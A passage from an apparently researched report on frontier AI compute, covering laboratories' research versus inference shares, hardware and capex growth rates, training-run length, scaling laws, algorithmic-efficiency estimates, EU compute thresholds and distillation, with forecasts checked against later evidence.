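Patel said a laboratory might use so little of its fleet because the chips are in different places, training across sites is difficult, and generating more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a better model. He expects final runs to take a larger share as AI systems automate more of the research and developers find ways to keep training models after release.

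Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed the power or the duration. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's S-1 contains no power figures and no breakdown of compute between research, training and serving. Patel named no source for the Mythos figures, though his firm's business is tracking data centers. The claim is plausible because it fits the pattern at OpenAI, but it is still one analyst's account.

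Anthropic has occasionally been more open. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic told the note's writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Patel is right, Mythos used nearly 20 times as much about a year later.

### Will serving customers take a larger share?

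Analysts disagree about whether inference for customers will crowd out research. In July 2026, Dwarkesh pointed out in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while laboratories' compute had only tripled. Revenue can keep growing faster than compute only if a company earns more on each unit of compute, through higher margins or higher prices, or uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Dwarkesh thought all of these were happening. He put OpenAI's inference share at close to 50% or higher, up from about a quarter in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives another reason to expect more pressure on research compute, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

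Patel argued the opposite a month later and acknowledged that most people disagreed with him. He put the current division at 50% research, 10% development of the models themselves and 40% inference. On those figures, final runs would take about a sixth of R&D compute, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found. He expects the inference share to fall because serving models has become so profitable. A megawatt costs a laboratory $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Patel thinks the laboratories will spend the profit on research that could make them worth far more, rather than pay it to shareholders.

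The evidence so far differs by company.

| Company and period | Inference for customers as a share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 44–54% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% |

OpenAI moved in the direction Dwarkesh describes, while Anthropic moved in the direction Patel describes. The figures for Anthropic, which Tom's Hardware reports from the company's S-1, cover only paying customers. Including free access to Claude would raise them to at most 49% and 34%, which is still a large fall. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reported a similar figure in November 2026, when only about 25% of Anthropic's computing capacity served paying customers.

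Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence that a laboratory can grow quickly without using a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, while its spending on serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Better hardware may have helped, since the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents has grown faster than their arithmetic speed.

But Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had available, so its serving share might have been higher with more chips. After a stock market listing, shareholders may also press it to serve more of that demand. Dwarkesh gave the example of a laboratory with 20 GW that earns $100 billion a year per gigawatt. Moving another 10% of its compute from customers to training would cost it $200 billion a year in revenue.

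Patel also noted that, more recently, Anthropic had kept adding compute while its revenue stopped accelerating, and he concluded that most of the new capacity must be going to R&D. The inference is weak, because price cuts can also slow revenue growth. Two models that Anthropic released in September 2026, shortly after the interview, cut the cost of typical tasks for its customers by 25–40%.

OpenAI's forecast is closer to Patel's view than its recent accounts are. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. Inference would average about a third of that spending, well below its share in 2025. But OpenAI has revised its forecasts repeatedly, and this one dates from early 2026, before Patel and Dwarkesh made their arguments.

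The split matters for estimates of training compute because R&D compute can grow at a different rate from the company's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending grew 3.8-fold, while its spending on R&D and internal use grew about 4.9-fold. At OpenAI in 2025, total compute spending grew 2.4-fold and R&D compute only about 1.8-fold, if the $9 billion projection was right. An analyst who assumed a constant split would have underestimated the growth of R&D compute at Anthropic and overestimated it at OpenAI.

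### How reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "inference". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is technically inference, but its purpose is training. Patel expects most compute to go to generating such attempts rather than serving paying customers. The claim that most compute will go to inference could therefore be true even if most compute does not serve customers.

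The parameter formula gives a rough estimate of the share of compute that goes to generation. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every generated token, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25%. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, the model generates ten tokens for each one used in training, and generation accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77%.

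Generation takes an even larger share of chip time because it uses the hardware less efficiently. The table is based on assumed utilization rates of 10% for generation and 40% for training.

| Attempts used for training | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| One in ten | 77% | 93% |

An outsider who saw the chips producing text 93% of the time might conclude that the cluster was serving customers. An outsider who knew it was doing reinforcement learning might apply a pretraining run's 40% utilization to all the chip-hours. Average utilization in the second row is only about 12%, so the resulting compute estimate would be more than three times too high.

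The European Commission's rule counts the discarded attempts as training compute. Epoch AI describes a harder case, in which a developer uses a large model to write synthetic data for a smaller one. Including the compute used to train the large model could make the smaller model's total many times larger, even though its own training run is unchanged.

Employees' use of AI also makes compute harder to categorize. Anthropic's staff use Claude at work, and Tom's Hardware's figure of at least 66% for R&D includes this internal use. When Claude writes code for an experiment, the computation is both inference for an employee and part of the research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so readers cannot separate this use from experiments and final training runs, even with the company's published accounts.

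## Extrapolating growth: why the series rise at different rates

The indicators described so far grow at different rates, from 1.7-fold a year for cloud companies' capex to about fivefold for frontier training compute. Anyone who projects a future training run's compute from past growth has to choose among these rates. Most of the rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and Epoch's other databases. The capex rate is from Epoch's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, and the supercomputer rate is from Pilz and colleagues.

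| Series | Growth per year | Period | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4–5× | 2018–2024 and since 2020, with few figures after early 2025 | 1,000–3,100× |
| OpenAI's fleet, in H100e | about 4× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 1,000× |
| World's AI computing power | 3.3× | Since 2022 | 390× |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | Since August 2024 | 390× |
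| OpenAI's fleet, in power | about 3× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 240× |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | 98× |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019 to March 2025 | 98× |
| Capex of five large cloud companies | 1.7× | Since March 2023 | 14× |

Choosing the wrong growth rate makes little difference at first, but the error compounds. Projections at 2.5-fold and 4.5-fold a year differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year, 5.8 after three and 19 after five. If we start from Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest training run in mid-2030 would use 4.9 × 10^28 FLOP at the lower rate and 9.2 × 10^29 at the higher one.

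### From spending to computing power

Capex grows more slowly than computing power because each dollar buys more arithmetic every year. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If accelerators take a constant share of capex, then:

growth in new computing power = 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5-fold a year

This matches the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The match is less reliable for any single year, because performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as customers moved to Blackwell. With 1.7-fold growth in capex, purchases of new computing power would have grown about 1.7-fold in a year when performance per dollar was flat, and about 3.4-fold in a year when it doubled.

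The capex trend has been steady. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a projection of $155.1 billion. If the trend continues, their capex will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the companies' cash capex was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money, so past capex growth becomes a weaker guide to future growth.

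World computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, while quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year. The rates differ partly because the computing power figure covers a longer period, which includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Growth in the total stock also responds slowly to changes in sales growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e at the end of the year were added that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, then settle toward 2.5-fold growth per year.

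The electrical power of OpenAI's fleet tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, which implies that arithmetic per watt rose by about a third a year. Pilz and colleagues found almost the same gain in leading supercomputers.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute has grown faster than most of the hardware series, mainly because developers have also made their training runs longer. Epoch AI separated the growth since 2018 into three factors, using the ten largest models at each point in time. Each share in the table is the logarithm of that factor's growth divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

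| Factor | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The three medians multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to the many models that are missing data on one or more of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilization may also have risen by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had utilization figures.

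Purchase records can show the number of chips and their speed, which together grew 2.4-fold a year, almost the same rate as the computing power of leading supercomputers. They can't show how long training runs last, and longer runs account for most of the remaining growth in training compute.

Pilz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing the effect of run length from the data on training runs. The computing speed that the largest runs required grew 3.4-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold for the largest company systems, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both rates use each system's speed in its fastest number format, so they include gains from the move to shorter formats. Developers can repeat those gains only by moving to even shorter ones.

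### Why run length has to level off

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has a reason not to start too early. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* describes the trade-off. Starting sooner leaves more time for training, but waiting gives access to better hardware and methods. Suppose that hardware and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, and that a run keeps whatever it started with. For a run of L years that ends on a fixed date:

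result ∝ L × g^(−L), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and training methods improve threefold, so g, their product, is about 4.05. The best length for a training run is then 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, they would reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

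The limit depends heavily on the assumption that a developer cannot improve a run after starting it. If the developer could adopt every new method during the run, only hardware progress would matter, and the best length would be 1 ÷ ln(1.35), or 3.3 years. If the methods are fixed at the start, the best length also depends on how fast new methods improve, which is uncertain. It is 12 months if methods improve twofold a year and less than six months if they improve sixfold.

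The LessWrong thread *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* questions whether developers behave as the model predicts. An Epoch researcher replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound, though other factors also affect how long developers train. The researcher estimated that runs across all notable models had lengthened by only about 30% a year and would therefore reach nine months around 2030 rather than 2027.

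Run length may already have stopped growing, well short of the limit. If Patel's account is right, pretraining Claude Mythos took about two months in 2026, while Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B took the equivalent of 78 days in 2024. However, reinforcement learning would add to Mythos's training time, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

If training runs stopped getting longer, the 4.17-fold growth in Epoch's decomposition would fall to 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but the supercomputer trend suggests their ability to do so is limited. Pilz and colleagues extended that trend to June 2030 and projected a leading system with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. It would need 9 GW of power, which they expect to be the main constraint.

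A 90-day run on the whole system at 40% utilization would use 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, 25 times as much. Extending the run to 8.6 months and doubling the speed with lower-precision arithmetic would still provide only about a quarter of that. The two trends can't both continue to 2030 unless developers train across several such systems.

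Single sites have recently grown faster than Pilz and colleagues' trend, but construction plans suggest a slowdown. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to stay on trend through the gigawatt campuses of 2026, but saw too few signs of 5 GW campuses by 2028 to be confident about later years. The evidence still supports that doubt, since the largest site that Epoch expects in 2028 has less than 2.5 GW. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so work on a 5 GW site would probably have to be under way already to finish by the end of 2028.

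### How long two laboratories can outgrow the world

A laboratory can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two laboratories, in practice OpenAI and Anthropic, that together use 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so they grow a third faster than the total:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

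Their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 84% in five. The table also shows what this would mean for everyone else.

| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of compute added that year | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1× |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3× |

Chip supply would constrain the two laboratories well before their share reached 100%, because in the fifth year they would have to take nearly every new chip in the world. The outcome is also sensitive to world growth. If that growth were 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, their share would double in 18 months and reach 80% in about three years.

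Once they can no longer outgrow the industry, their growth depends on how fast it can produce chips. For compute to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold a year, even if performance per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because even flat spending would add chips every year.

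Epoch AI calls its calculation naive, and the fourfold rate is based on only two years of data from OpenAI. Some of the remaining compute may also not be for sale. Epoch estimates that five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta together owned about a third. If they kept all of it, the two laboratories would reach their ceiling after a little over four years. But Google already rents chips to Anthropic, so the ceiling could be higher.

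### Epoch's and Patel's expectations

Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing about fourfold a year in H100e through 2026. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. For 2027, OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold.

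Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects the two companies' share of new compute to be about 30% in 2026, 40–50% in 2027 and perhaps 70–80% in 2028. His 2026 figure matches the share in the first year of Epoch's illustration, but his 2028 figure is about a year ahead of it.

His figures for 2026 are only roughly consistent. He says the world will add 30 GW, and that each laboratory will grow from 2 GW or less to more than 5 GW. If they end the year with 5–6 GW each, together they will have taken 20–29% of the new capacity.

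His claim about 2028 also depends on whether shares are measured in electrical power or computing power. He expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, for a total of a little over 200 GW. The middle of his ranges would take the two laboratories from 12 GW at the end of 2026 to about 87 GW, or 43% of the total. Their share of computing power would be higher, because more of their chips would be new than in the world as a whole, and newer chips are faster per watt. If a watt added in 2027 or 2028 does 1.8 times as much arithmetic as an older one, which is two years of the efficiency trend that Pilz and colleagues found, the laboratories would have about half of the world's computing power. At three times, the low end of Patel's estimate, they would have 54%.

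Patel raises several objections himself. Compute has typically cost $10–15 million per megawatt a year, but he thinks the laboratories would have to pay $25–50 million to get 70% of the compute. He doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much. If regulation or safety concerns keep the laboratories from releasing their best models, the laboratories will earn less from each megawatt and be less able to outbid others.

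### Checking a forecast from 2024

When Patel described Microsoft's fiber deals in October 2024, he also made several forecasts about cluster size and training compute. Enough time has passed to check most of them.

| Forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The largest cluster of 2025 has 300,000–500,000 GPUs, perhaps across several sites | About 340,000 at the two Colossus sites in Memphis |
| That cluster equals about 1 million H100s | About 550,000 H100e at the same sites |
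| One site reaches a gigawatt in 2026 | New Carlisle and Colossus 2 both did |
| A model uses 10^30 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 | The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 |

The Colossus figure in the first row assumes that the sites had 200,000 Hopper chips and that the rest were Blackwells. On that basis, Patel's chip count was right, but his estimate of computing power was almost double what it should have been. He assumed that every GPU would be two to three times as fast as an H100, but more than half of those in Memphis were still Hoppers.

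Amazon's New Carlisle campus shows how much the unit matters. At the end of 2025, it had about 740,000 Trainium2 chips, or 500,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. That was more chips than Patel's upper bound of 700,000, but half the computing power he expected.

The multi-site version of the forecast can't be checked because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published how many of OpenAI's chips could work on one training job. OpenAI's whole fleet had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a linked cluster of a million.

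Patel was right that a gigawatt site would exist in 2026, although he was discussing Microsoft's plans, and Amazon and SpaceXAI reached that size first. His longer forecast assumed that the computing power of clusters would grow tenfold a year. But the largest single site grew only 3.3-fold a year, from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to about 500,000 at the end of 2025.

The forecast of 10^30 FLOP is harder to judge because Patel counted pretraining, post-training, the generation of synthetic data for both, and some of the compute a model uses to search for answers. Nobody has published a total that includes all of these for any model, so even the starting point is unknown.

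For a single run in the usual sense, the forecast looks too high. Training compute would have to grow an average of 8.8-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2028, or 5.4-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2029. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, it would reach that level in the spring of 2030. A 90-day run of that size, at 40% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, would need 325 million H100e. The world's stock will be only about 310 million H100e at the end of 2028 if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

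Patel's broader count makes the forecast more plausible. By the estimate in the previous section, all of OpenAI's chips performed about 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, half of it for R&D. With fourfold growth each year, OpenAI's R&D compute would reach about 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP in 2029. The forecast could come true if Patel's definition covers nearly everything a laboratory does to develop a model, and if OpenAI can quadruple its fleet every year through 2029. Epoch's headroom calculation suggests that sustaining this growth for that long would be difficult.

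### Training pauses and late buildings

Growth rates also mislead when hardware and training fall out of step. If a run is delayed, an analyst who expects it on the original date will overestimate the compute in use by:

error = yearly growth ^ (delay in years)

At fivefold growth, a delay of two weeks causes an error of 6%, three months 50%, and six months a factor of 2.2.

Some training delays have nothing to do with hardware. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, which Patel cited as a sign that the laboratories were slowing down. By its own account, OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Neither decision reduced the number of chips it had, so purchase and power records would look the same either way. An analyst who assumed that the run had started on August 1 and continued to the end of November would overestimate its compute by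 almost 30%.

A long gap between training and release has the opposite effect, making growth seem slower than it was, because databases usually date a model by its release. Patel said in August that the best model in existence had finished training in February but was not yet public. Databases would record that run at least six months late.

Construction delays can leave a site with less hardware than planned. Meta's Prometheus, for example, was still short of its planned million H100e in late November 2026, so a run on the whole site would have had at least 23% less computing power than the plan implied. At the recent growth rate of the largest sites, that shortfall equals about two and a half months of growth.

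More such delays are possible. Patel expects restrictions on new data centers in New York and Texas to reduce supply and raise costs. If a building is late, however, the chips' owner may be able to install them elsewhere, so the developer's total fleet could grow on schedule while its largest cluster falls behind.

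## From training compute to capability

An outsider who knew a model's exact training compute would still not know what the model can do. Researchers estimate capability from compute using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a common scaling law for this loss:

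loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and tokens, both of which require more compute, and each improvement requires more than the last. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

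The formula doesn't include time, so to predict when a model will first be able to do something, a forecaster also needs to know how low the loss must be for that ability and how quickly developers will reach that loss. Erben and colleagues find that pretraining compute predicts loss well, predicts average performance over many tasks only weakly, and is unreliable for any single task. For example, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a standard set of math problems. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% while adding only about 2% to its training compute.

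### How fast efficiency improves

Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same result. If this algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 now. The term is slightly misleading because it also covers improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the gain.

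The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it really has, and estimates how fast this difference grows each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold).

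Estimates from other kinds of data are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for image classification, or 2.5-fold a year. It also cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, after removing the effect of better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2–6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

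Estimates from recent benchmarks are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, which is also the basis of Epoch AI's capability index. They assumed that:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes. They then measured how fast b rose among the leading models:

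yearly efficiency gain = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated gain. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Including statistical error, the estimated gain ranges from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

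The highest estimates instead measure how fast other developers catch up with an ability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the models that reached a given score on a common index with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of that series is the catch-up rate. Its median across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

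The slopes for individual scores run from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. After a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected to including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the author removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter also noted that newer models may be tuned for benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute by using more compute to answer. Even so, the commenter expected a 13-fold drop over the following year for one score, so 16-fold is much easier to defend than 60-fold.

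### One hardware trend, five forecasts

The choice among these estimates can matter more than the choice of hardware trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. The result is 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the compute a developer would need to get the same result with the old methods. The table keeps combined hardware and investment growth at 3.75-fold a year and changes only the efficiency gain.

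| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Effective compute after two years | Time to reach 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Low end of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 14× | 5.2 years |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 127× | 2.9 years |
| 6× | Center of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 506× | 2.2 years |
| 16× | MIRI's median, for catching up | 3,600× | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI's average, for catching up | 50,600× | 1.3 years |

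Moving from threefold to sixfold quadruples the two-year result. Replacing the 2.5-fold growth in investment with the 1.7-fold growth in cloud companies' capex would only about halve the second row, from 127 to 59. The last two rows are a poor basis for forecasting the world's best model, because its developer has nobody to catch up with.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that efficiency would improve just as fast if hardware growth slowed. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest it might not. They compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured yearly gain may therefore come from using the same few inventions at larger scales. If so, a forecaster who lowers only the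 hardware growth rate will overestimate progress. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating to 10^23.

### What this means for compute thresholds

Rising efficiency weakens rules that use a fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, because models with the same ability can later be trained with far less compute. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that once required 10^25 FLOP requires 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it requires 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

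Erben and colleagues discuss this problem in their study for the Commission's research center, although their views are not the Commission's official position. They still consider cumulative training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before release, because a developer can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They recommend a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model with a certain capability. They would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year.

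They also think post-training has weakened the link between compute and ability. Their example is DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Post-training used about 20% of R1's compute, but they believe it improved the model's reasoning far more than that share suggests. They acknowledge that this is only one example.

### The case for counting the whole fleet

If efficiency gains come mainly from experiments, a laboratory with more chips for research should achieve more of these gains. Its chip fleet may then predict its progress better than the compute used in its latest final training run.

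OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports this. Its spending on R&D compute rose, but its final training run probably shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so an analyst who looked only at final runs would have expected GPT-5 to be worse. Instead, GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. With their average k, OpenAI would have needed e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or 28 times, GPT-4.5's compute to make that improvement without better methods or data.

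Experiments need a lot of compute partly because improvements that work in small models often fail in large ones, as a researcher who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 has pointed out. If a laboratory tested ideas at a tenth of the scale of Claude Mythos's pretraining run, each test would take about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate based on Patel's figures, as much as was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Twenty such tests would use twice as much compute as the Mythos run.

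The argument is weaker if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace research compute with research labor, and gets opposite results from two models. In the first, labor and compute are good substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, and finds almost no substitution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive and proposes that laboratories randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

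### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the broadest evidence on how final training compute relates to capability. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With ten times as much compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%. They attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute.

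Compute predicts capability much less well away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Small developers would need 61 times as much compute to match the results of the most efficient developer. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. An outsider who knows a model's exact training compute could therefore still be badly wrong about its capability.

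The frontier result may overstate the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last, and report that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter formula. If compute grew 5,000-fold from there, GPT-4.5 would have used 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times the high end of the range implied by Epoch AI's assumptions. If it used less, other factors would account for more of its performance. The data also end five months before the release of GPT-5, a model that breaks the pattern.

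### Chinese laboratories and distillation

Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories have 100–200 MW of computing capacity at most, except ByteDance, which has significantly more. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was roughly 10 to 20 times as much. Yet he thinks that, judging by public information, the Chinese laboratories are not far behind given how little compute they have.

We can calculate how far behind they should be if compute and efficiency were all that mattered:

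delay in years = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

With a threefold gain each year, a laboratory with a tenth to a twentieth of the compute would need 2.1 to 2.7 years to match a given result. With MIRI's median of 16-fold, it would need 10 to 13 months. We would therefore expect a small gap if followers improve much faster than the leaders did.

The comparison changes if we look at final runs instead of fleets. A Chinese laboratory with 200 MW could match the power Patel gives for Claude Mythos's pretraining by using its whole fleet for two months, but it could not match the research that came before. The Chinese case is stronger evidence against the fleet argument than against the importance of training compute. It suggests that a laboratory can benefit from experiments it did not run, by reading published papers or learning from other companies' models.

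Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax, mentioned earlier, suggests that at least one Chinese developer has used an American model's outputs on a large scale. But according to Epoch's newsletter, distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models have kept up.

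Distillation makes a student model's training compute a poor guide to its ability, because much of the compute behind that ability went into the teacher model. The definition that Erben and colleagues propose would only partly correct for this. It counts the compute a teacher uses to score the student's possible answers during training, but generally not the compute used to produce a dataset that other developers could reuse. However, distillation alone does not produce a model better than the teacher, so a developer that wants to lead still needs its own compute or ideas.

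Patel does not name a source for the power figures or use a benchmark to measure the gap. American laboratories have also held back some of their best models, so the gap between the best models in existence may be larger than the gap between released ones. Power is an imperfect measure too. In a forecast for 2029, Patel treats 50 GW of mostly Chinese-made chips as equivalent to 20 GW of American ones, so a laboratory that relies on Chinese chips has less computing power than one running American chips on the same amount of electricity.

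### Five laboratories compared

If chip fleet size predicts capability, the laboratories with the most chips at the end of 2025 should have had the best models in late 2026. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026, so the table separates these two laboratories from the other three.

| Laboratory | Rank by fleet, end of 2025 | Rank by best model, November 2026 |
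|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1–2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3–5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1–2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4 | 3–5 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 3–5 |

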